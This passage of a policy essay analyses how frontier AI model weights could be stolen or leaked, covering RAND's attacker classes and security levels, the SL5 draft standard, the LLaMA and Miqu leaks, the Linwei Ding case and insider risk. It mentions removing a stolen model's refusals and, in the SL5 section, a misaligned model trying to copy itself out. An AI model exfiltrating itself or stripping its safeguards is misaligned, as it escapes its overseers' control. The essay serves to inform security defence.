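Maiwald and colleagues put the price of using an H100, an Nvidia accelerator of this kind, at $4 an hour. At that rate, the 25 cost $100 an hour, or about $880,000 for a year of continuous use. The holder can shrink the model by storing each parameter less precisely, though this lowers its quality somewhat. For comparison, Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, is 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast.

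| Model | Size of weights | 80 GB accelerators | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 25 | $100 |
| Example, 8 bits per parameter | 1 TB | 13 | $52 |
| Example, 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 7 | $28 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 18 | $72 |

These are minimums, because each conversation also needs working memory and fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. A thief who rents the accelerators also risks being noticed by the cloud company. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on dangerous open-weight models could work partly because users depend on download sites and on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that offshore facilities are much harder to reach. An order for twenty-five accelerators is also small and need not look suspicious.

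### Does heavy computing at run time protect against small groups?

Holding stolen weights in memory may cost less than running the model at its best. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers have made large gains on complex problems by letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth in this run-time computing would lower the importance of securing the weights of closed models. If the best results need a great deal of computing for every task, stealing the weights doesn't give a thief the means to use the model fully. The version published by the research centre GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses the milder phrase "somewhat lower".

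*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post, argues that a terrorist group would struggle to find the money or equipment to get much output from a stolen model, and that between two states with the same weights, the advantage might go to the one with more chips and electricity. But the post adds that if heavy run-time computing lets developers reach the same ability with fewer parameters, the file is smaller and easier to smuggle out. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also notes that run-time computing does not need the large central data centres that training does, so a thief could presumably spread the work over several modest sites.

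Falling costs weaken Ord's argument further. Toner's case for an adaptation buffer rests on how quickly the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls. If, for illustration, that cost fell tenfold a year, a project that needs $1 million of run-time computing now would need $100,000 in a year and $10,000 in two.

A thief would not get all of that saving. The cost of reaching a score falls partly because developers release more efficient models, and a stolen copy does not benefit from those releases. It gets cheaper to run only as chips and software improve, or if the thief manages to compress it. Once newer models offer the same ability for almost nothing, the thief may no longer need the stolen one. Run-time costs therefore offer the most protection in the first months after a theft, when the stolen model is also most valuable.

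How much they protect depends on the intended use. Someone planning a biological attack mainly wants good answers, and a single copy of the example model could produce more text than the attacker had time to read. Hacking may need more computing power, but not necessarily enough to be very expensive. Astra spent a total of 41 hours on its attack against the public version of a browser. Renting 25 accelerators for that long would cost about $4,100, though Astra may have used far more hardware. Ord's argument is much stronger for uses that need thousands of copies working at once, such as automating a country's AI research or replacing the officials whose support a coup would otherwise need.

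### Which thieves the premise fits

Premise 2 holds almost without qualification for the intelligence service of a major power. Such a service can assign engineers to retrain the model, have biologists write whatever the developer filtered out, and run the result in its country's own data centres. Its supply of chips limits how many copies it can run, but each copy would still lack the safeguards.

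The premise also holds for a well-funded criminal group that wants to hack. Removing refusals is cheap, the group can rent or buy the hardware, and filtering the training data is unlikely to help much, because hacking draws on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful to everyone else. Biology is different because, if the developer had filtered the data strictly, the group would need specialist texts and someone able to choose them, and it might not have either.

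A lone attacker or a small terrorist cell would have trouble doing any of this without help. Whether they could misuse stolen weights depends on what the original thief does next. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. If a thief posted a frontier model's weights online, where they could spread as Meta's LLaMA did after its 2023 leak, skilled people would probably remove its refusals and compress it within weeks. The small group would then need only enough hardware to run the modified model, or an account with someone already running it.

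## RAND's attacker categories and security levels

Whether anyone can steal a model depends on the thief's resources and the laboratory's defences. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, sorts attacks into five classes by *operational capacity* (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five *security levels* (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should stop attacks in the class with the same number.

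### How RAND built the scale

RAND assumed that frontier models would be very large, which makes copying them easier to notice or block. It also assumed that customers would expect online access at any time, so a company could not keep the models in a locked room with no network connection. The second assumption makes the highest security levels much harder to achieve.

RAND's security levels measure protection only against the theft or copying of weights. They do not cover sabotage, such as poisoning a model's training data or taking it out of service. They also do not cover misuse by customers, though a few of the measures, such as blocking suspicious queries, hinder that too. RAND does not say which models need which level.

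RAND's evidence is mostly expert opinion. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 14 held senior posts at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in national security. The rest were security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage, and held workshops where the experts could debate the estimates in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and RAND encouraged them to start with the estimates they thought were wrong. If nobody challenged an estimate, the experts may have agreed with it or just not considered it.

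### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class of operation by the people, time, money and access available to it. The class names only suggest which organisations might carry out such operations.

| Class | Name | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One broadly capable person working for several days, with no existing infrastructure or access | $1,000 |
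| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person working for several weeks, with some hacking infrastructure but no access | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals working for several months, with major infrastructure or some existing access | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including hacking and espionage, working for a year with the resources of a state | $10 million |
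| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with access a state has built up over decades | $1 billion |

The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do anything an OC3 operation can. They are also rough thresholds on a continuum, and the gaps between them are uneven. The budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

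The same country may carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND thinks the leading states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but can give top priority to only a handful. It cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. How badly a state wants a laboratory's model may therefore concern the laboratory more than which state it is, and a state's interest can change suddenly when a better model is released.

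### Thirty-eight ways in

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 in nine categories. RAND included a method if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

| Category | Vectors | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
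| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from the equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick for someone to find |
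| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment before the victim buys it |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Few of RAND's historical examples involve AI companies, and many needed little technical skill. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. Anyone who picked it up could read details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen without having to get past the airport's main security system. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, partly by tricking employees with tailored messages.

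Other attackers exploited the access given to cleaners and service companies. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, attached devices that recorded keystrokes to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Hackers stole the financial details of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, by breaking into the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning and using that company's access to Target's network.

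RAND concludes from this variety that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since better encryption, for example, would not have stopped the cleaners.

### What a feasibility score measures

For each class of attacker, RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores for human intelligence:

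| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation, for example as an investor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by some of the organisation's leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The assumed victim is an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. An attack counts as successful if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if it doesn't end in theft. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given its cost and risk. RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of expert opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of figures. It discarded opinions that documented attacks contradicted.

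RAND used the scores to help set the levels, putting each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it guards against. Criminal groups score 4 for bribery, so protection against bribery starts at SL3. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. Getting an agent hired is one of them, and a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore it. RAND suspects that many companies are not thinking about these eight at all. RAND also adjusted the levels based on the experts' advice about how measures work together and how much redundancy a system needs.

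A score of 1 is not zero, however. Suppose a method gives a criminal group a 15% chance. RAND would score it 1 and might leave the countermeasure out of SL3. If ten groups each tried once, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the total in this way. It also expects its scores for states to be too low, because most state attacks never become public and the experts cannot score methods they have not heard of.

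### What changes from one level to the next

RAND words its definitions more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

| Level | What it should stop | Where the weights are | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Mostly on an ordinary cloud provider's machines | None specified |
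| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Only on servers, never on laptops | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | In a few centrally managed places, on machines with no less secure uses | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | In physically separate systems with a few controlled connections | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5) | On a completely isolated network, or sealed in special tamper-proof hardware | 8 |

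Each level includes all the measures of those below it. Most of the measures in SL1 and SL2 are good practice for any company, done thoroughly. At SL1, the security team can be one person, and staff have about two weeks to install software updates. SL2 shortens that deadline to a week for personal devices, and SL3 shortens it to two days for critical fixes. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger, and SL4 calls for about 100 people.

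Higher security levels also restrict access to the weights more tightly. At SL2 the whole relevant development team may work directly with the weights. From SL3 even authorised staff must go through an interface that makes copying hard, or work on an isolated network. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a cap on what they can take out, at most 50 should be able to use the isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. At SL4 neither one person nor two people together can physically reach the weights without further approval, and at SL5 nobody works with the system alone.

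The levels also differ in what the laboratory trusts. At SL1, RAND advises using established commercial products, because a home-made system is more likely to add flaws than remove them. At SL3, software enforces the rules wherever possible, so that security depends less on employees remembering them. At SL4, the laboratory no longer relies on software at critical points and builds the protection into hardware. For instance, it might limit how fast data can leave by using a low-capacity cable. At SL5, it doesn't take the hardware on trust either, so engineers prove mathematically that key components work as designed, and the laboratory buys only from suppliers recommended by sources such as national security agencies.

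The last column of the table counts layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately and fail the whole system if any layer fails. RAND wants more layers at higher levels mainly because of zero-days, flaws for which no patch exists. An attacker with fifty zero-days could get through more layers than an attacker with two.

Some invented numbers illustrate why. If a criminal group has a 30% chance of breaking any one layer, and the layers are independent, its chance of breaking two is 0.3², or 9%. A state with an 80% chance against each layer would get through two layers 64% of the time, four layers 41% of the time and eight layers 17% of the time. Even eight layers here give less protection against the state than two give against the criminals. Real layers often share a supplier, an administrator or a piece of software, which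 makes a breach of all of them more likely than this calculation suggests.

### One laboratory, three attackers

An engineer who has fallen out with her manager could steal the 2-terabyte model from the first section if her laboratory is at SL2. She helps train the model, so she already has permission to work with the weights. The system logs what she does and the security team looks for stray copies, but it may not find hers before she leaves with it. RAND explicitly says that SL2 does not cover insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, she could not read the file directly and would need a second person's approval to change the code that guards the weights, though she might still be able to take out a gigabyte a month.

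A criminal group starts with no access, but it can break into an employee's computer or bribe an engineer. Either might be enough to steal the weights from a laboratory at SL2. At SL3, a bribe is much less useful because the engineer cannot copy the weights, and a hacker who steals her password meets the same restrictions. The group would have to break through two independent layers of security, probably with zero-days it had bought or found.

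A state can do all this and also get its own trained agent hired, a method that RAND scores at 3 for an ordinary operation. The agent may well pass the background checks that SL3 requires, and the state's hackers, with better tools, can attack the two layers from outside. SL4 makes this harder. Any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see it and object, and critical protections are in hardware that the agent cannot reprogram.

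If a state makes stealing the model weights a top priority, it can spend years trying. It could tamper with equipment before the laboratory buys it, threaten the families of several employees, or invest in the company and press for access. At security level 5 (SL5), the laboratory would inspect every device on the isolated network about once a week and give key staff bodyguards. RAND claims only that SL5 might plausibly stop such an attack.

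### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some wanted slightly more protection at SL3 and others slightly less. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The benchmarks are therefore least certain at the levels meant to stop states, which have the most money to spend on stealing a model.

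Experts disagreed in particular about how many people should be allowed access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposed giving most staff interfaces that let them use the weights but not copy them, so that the number would matter less.

The experts also disagreed about outflow limits, which cap how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm that work. RAND agreed at least partly with the supporters. It required hardware limits at SL4 and suggested a yearly cap of 5% of the size of the weights, but said more research is needed to set the right figure.

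The experts overwhelmingly agreed that every laboratory needs modern, well-run security foundations and that confidential computing would be a major improvement once it was ready. They agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which of them improved security most, though the second question may matter more to a laboratory with a limited budget.

In 2024, RAND wrote of the top level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not believe that the products and methods then available could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Nobody had yet built the sealed hardware it recommended for serving a model to customers, and some of the other measures would take years. RAND expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies.

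### Objections to the scale

A numbered list of measures can encourage companies to treat it as a checklist. A company that met every item for SL3 could still have a forgotten copy of the weights on an old server, or a bad habit that no list mentions. RAND concedes that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's real needs. It says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a security team can reach the same goal in other ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the scale to research secrets for RAND in 2026, likewise call their version "conditional rather than prescriptive".

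RAND also argues that general security frameworks are a worse option when the public bears the risk. They let each organisation set its own goals, so two companies can mean very different things by "strong protection". That is tolerable when a company's mistakes would mostly harm itself, but a theft of dangerous weights would harm other people, so governments need a way to compare companies' claims. I find no better reply in a field where nobody can test defences by having a state attack a laboratory repeatedly.

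A single scale also groups attackers who have little in common. The engineer and the criminal group are both OC3, although she has access without hacking tools and the group has hacking tools without access. A terrorist organisation with money but no skilled hackers does not fit well in any category. RAND responds that defending against the engineer costs about as much as defending against the group, so it combined the measures against both in SL3. Its OC3 scores describe whichever member of the class is best at each method. This is cautious, but a company that worries about only one of these attackers may pay for protection it does not need.

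RAND's weakest answer is to the objection that outsiders cannot check a rating. It says that judging whether a real system meets a level is challenging and even controversial. From SL2 upwards it calls for outside specialists to test the defences, but they report to the company. SL4 also requires the company to keep important details of its security secret, so the public can learn less about how better-protected laboratories are defended. According to the speaker in *Security*, laboratories do not publicly state their levels, so outsiders have to estimate them.

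### Turning SL5 into requirements

Two years after RAND's report, the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the top level. It keeps RAND's OC5 attacker category. The task force aims to give laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and wants them to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

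Version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted that May, covers only work that a laboratory must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, ordering suitable chips and setting up staff vetting. It is an overlay on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the draft fills in some of them for SL5. For example, one control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort, and the draft limits this to people with the highest of five clearance levels and requires at least two of them at a time.

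The draft also covers more than RAND's report did. Its scope includes research secrets, the data that goes into a model and the model's outputs, and it addresses sabotage as well as theft. It classes a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but it doesn't yet have measures specifically for that.

Its main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory would benefit more from using a model internally than from serving customers, which removes much of the difficulty RAND saw in keeping a model both isolated and online. Thiergart and colleagues can therefore require a network with no outside connections. It may link several sites, but the weights stay in smaller *Weight Enclaves* within it, each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Anything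 too big for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make training one model across several sites impractical.

The buildings meet some of the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and shielding against stray electronic signals. The chips must be able to stop their host computer from reading their memory. Laboratories have to request such features during chip design because nobody can add them later.

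The draft leaves several central questions open. It gives no figure for the outflow limit, and it doesn't settle whether suitable chips will be ready in time or whether links between sites can withstand an attack by a state. A company's own security chief or site security manager certifies its buildings, and the draft also leaves open whether this offers meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. So far, the standard has made SL5 more specific without making it much easier for outsiders to check.

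Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, because it cannot see some records that a government can. Gekker and colleagues argue that only governments have the powers and capabilities SL5 needs. They also say companies have too little reason to pay for it, because each extra layer of security costs much more than the last and most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. They suggest that governments share the cost, guarantee purchases or provide common facilities.

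## Leaks by people with access, from LLaMA onwards

RAND's security levels describe the systems in which a laboratory keeps its weights. They would have made no difference to the two best-known losses of weights so far, because in both cases the developer itself had sent the file to outsiders.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on several benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft let outsiders use their newest models only through a chatbot or a programming interface, while Meta sent the weights to applicants it approved case by case. According to VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories could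 apply. The licence barred commercial use, a restriction Meta said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so no central server has to hold it. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a request that mocked the application process, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. The researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

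The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* attributes the leak to an unknown person to whom Meta had given access. Shawn Presser, an engineer who wrote instructions for downloading the models, said on GitHub, where he posts as shawwn, that he had downloaded his "from Facebook, actually", not from the 4chan copy. The weakness was Meta's access policy. Once the company had sent the file, only a licence agreement stopped a recipient from publishing it, so the model could have leaked even if Meta had had SL5 protection in its own buildings.

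The files were small by today's standards. At 16 bits per parameter the four models together take up about 230 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in just over five hours. Running them was harder for some people than for others:

| Version | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
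| 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |

gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that one user had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory the day after the leak. The best gaming cards of the time had just enough memory for this. The 13-billion-parameter version needed a single A100, a data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, told reporters that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version "at all, let alone efficiently". A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that reduced the hardware needed by storing each parameter in about 4 bits, and could run the smaller models on a laptop.

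Meta did not deny the leak. It told VICE that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers and also sent takedown requests. GitHub told one user that Meta considered the posted model a copyright infringement, and the user's page went offline.

Other people were already building on the models. Stanford researchers trained the smallest version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They soon withdrew their public demonstration because it gave false and troubling answers. A university could have got the weights from Meta lawfully, so Alpaca might have existed without the leak. People also used LLaMA to write their Tinder profiles and conversations.

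On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the LLaMA "leak", a word they put in quotation marks. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and had done little to restrict what it would answer. As an example, they said ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a parent's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own computers. Researchers using it that way would have had no copy to leak, though the senators conceded that having the full model allows research and testing that closed systems don't.

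### The Mistral leak

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer that kept its best models closed. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection on social media, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had distributed fairly openly. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but commented on the page that the poster might consider attribution.

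Mistral had more reason than Meta to trust its recipients, since it had chosen a few business customers instead of approving applicants from all over the world. But a company that sends weights to a business customer is trusting every employee there who can open the file. Mensch's calm is understandable, since Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, which anyone could already download, and had better models by then.

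### Why nobody can recall a copy

Both leaks support premise 3, that possession cannot be undone. A copy of a file works as well as the original, making another costs almost nothing, and nobody keeps a register of who has one. To reverse a leak, the developer would have to get every holder to delete every copy. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, which is absurdly generous. On average ten copies would remain, and the chance that none did would be

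0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%,

or about one in 23,000, if the holders decide independently. One surviving copy is enough to start the spread again.

Takedown requests can still make a leaked model harder for casual users to find, because a website with a legal address and other business to protect will usually comply. Companies are also unlikely to build products on files they have no right to use. But takedowns don't remove copies from private hard drives, and a torrent keeps working as long as anyone still shares the file. The people they deter are mostly not the ones who would plan an attack.

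Watermarks and tracing are meant to identify the leaker. The Center for AI Safety compares the problem to that of film studios, which mark the preview copies they send to critics. A developer could give each recipient slightly different weights, or train each copy to give its own secret response to an unusual prompt. If a copy appeared online, the developer could check its mark to see who had received it. Meta evidently didn't mark LLaMA's weights this way, since Di Ferrante found the leaked files identical to the official ones.

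A mark may discourage a recipient who fears being sued or fired. It is less effective against someone who retrains or compresses the model to weaken the mark, or who compares two recipients' copies to find where they differ. An entire office may share one copy, so the mark may not identify who leaked it. The newsletter also suggests encrypting the weights, but a recipient who can decrypt them to run the model can pass on the decrypted version. Hardware that keeps the decrypted weights hidden from its user, discussed later, might solve that problem.

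Leaked copies remain usable but become less important over time, as Toner's argument implies. The LLaMA files leaked in March 2023 still work, but hardly anyone would now choose them over a newer free model.

### What the predictions of 2023 got right

Jeffrey Ladish responded to the LLaMA leak by warning people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quotes him adding that open-sourcing such models was a terrible idea. The senators feared fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. Presser expected the good to outweigh the bad "by at least tenfold", and probably closer to a hundredfold.

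More than three years later, nobody has traced a catastrophe to either leak. The smaller harms are harder to judge. In *‘RedPilled AI’*, Siegel (2023) described language models as a new weapon for online radicalisation on 4chan, where the LLaMA leak began. Criminals use AI to write phishing messages, but they were already using ChatGPT for that before the senators wrote, as the senators acknowledged in their letter, and many better models have since become available. LLaMA's share would be very hard to work out. Ladish was probably right about the trend, but there is little evidence that the leak contributed much to it.

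This record is some evidence against the forecasts about spam, because LLaMA could write spam well, but it is almost no help in judging whether stealing a much stronger model would be catastrophic. Even if premise 5 is true and some holders would cause a catastrophe if they could, LLaMA could not have helped them much, so the chance of seeing no catastrophe from it would still have been close to 100%. That chance is also close to 100% if the premise is false, so the absence of a catastrophe gives little reason to accept or reject the premise. The relevant comparison is with a model like Astra, which can attack a browser by itself.

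The LLaMA leak showed how quickly a valuable file spreads and how quickly volunteers make it cheaper to run. Both results should worry a developer whose model would be dangerous if stolen. The leak did not show whether safeguards survive theft, since the model had hardly any to remove.

The leak also benefited researchers who would never have received an invitation, because they could now examine, compress and retrain a capable model. Much of today's free software for running models at home began with LLaMA. When the senators wrote to Meta, supporters of open development objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, accused them of "politics of intimidation" in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The same article reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting.

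That July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with permission for most commercial uses. The leak may have made this decision easier by showing that wide release attracted thousands of unpaid developers without causing disaster. But Meta was probably already moving toward open releases. According to the senators, its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Much of what is known about removing safeguards, including most of the experiments described above, depends on models that Meta and others later chose to release. If a policy had prevented every release, defenders would know less about what a thief can do.

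### The case of Linwei Ding

The LLaMA and Mistral leakers worked outside the companies whose models they posted. Employees can take things that outsiders never receive. The best-documented case of this at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded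 the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024, nearly two years after he started copying.

Ding took designs, which prosecutors described as information about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) mentions chip blueprints meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia. None of this would let anyone run a Google model. His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating breaches of Google's staff rules as crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

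In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with it. Ding had stressed China's national AI policy to investors and applied to a talent programme run by the city of Shanghai, but Chhabria did not think this was enough. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

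On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities in the group of MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that invests in start-ups. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

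Ding was a feeble and disorganised thief, yet he copied Google's files for almost a year, so a careful thief could presumably do better. But the case is weaker evidence about weights than it looks. Even if each page he took was a megabyte, he removed only 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the example model. Google's engineers also have to read design documents to do their jobs, so the copy-proof interfaces that RAND recommends for weights would do little to protect those documents. The case fits Brundage's view that research secrets are harder to guard than weights.

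The light sentence also weakens Karnofsky's point about deterrence. Each of the seven trade-secret counts carried up to ten years in prison, and Ding got less than one year for all of them. Someone who thought a stolen model was worth tens of millions of dollars might accept that risk.

### Why insiders are hard to stop

Most security measures keep out people who should not have access. Insiders already have access, so the laboratory has to judge from their behaviour alone whether an ordinary task is part of a leak. For example, staff routinely copy models to new servers, and an insider can leak a model in the same way by copying it to a server that belongs to someone else.

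The risk of a leak or theft depends heavily on how many people can copy the weights. If, for illustration, each of n people independently had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or stealing them, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People able to copy the weights | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
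| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

Better vetting also helps, but less than one might expect. If it halved each person's chance of leaking the weights, a laboratory with 1,000 people with access would still face a 39% risk of a leak in a single year. Cutting the number to 100 would reduce the risk to 10% without better vetting. RAND's suggested limit of 20 people able to make copies seems less strict given these figures.

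Vetting is difficult partly because motives vary. Ding apparently wanted to get rich and run a company. Employers know financial motives best, and they can look for debts, secret side jobs or unexplained wealth. Good pay reduces the temptation, though perhaps not by much if a rival would pay enough for the model.

People who leak out of conviction are harder to detect. In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists secret files from the US National Security Agency because he believed the public should know about its surveillance, and a pay rise would not have changed his mind. An AI engineer might similarly believe that powerful models should belong to everyone, or that their employer is hiding a danger. Many respectable people hold such views, so a laboratory cannot sensibly treat them as a warning sign. Mensch's account of the Mistral leak suggests a more ordinary motive, enthusiasm.

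A blackmailer can use a secret or a vulnerable relative to force an employee to leak the weights, even one who has no wish to harm the company and passed every check honestly. States are best placed to coerce employees and to get their own agents hired, which the next section covers. Anthropic excludes some insiders from the threats its security standard is meant to stop.

Staff lists also understate the number of insiders. Snowden worked for a contractor, and a laboratory depends on cloud companies, maintenance firms and outside testers whose employees it did not choose. Contractors have already misused Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although they gained access to its capabilities without stealing the weights. A laboratory can write security rules into its contracts, but it will often learn that a supplier has broken them only after something has gone wrong.

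### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* stated that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. The cases above are consistent with this, because people with access leaked LLaMA and Miqu, and Ding took designs rather than weights.

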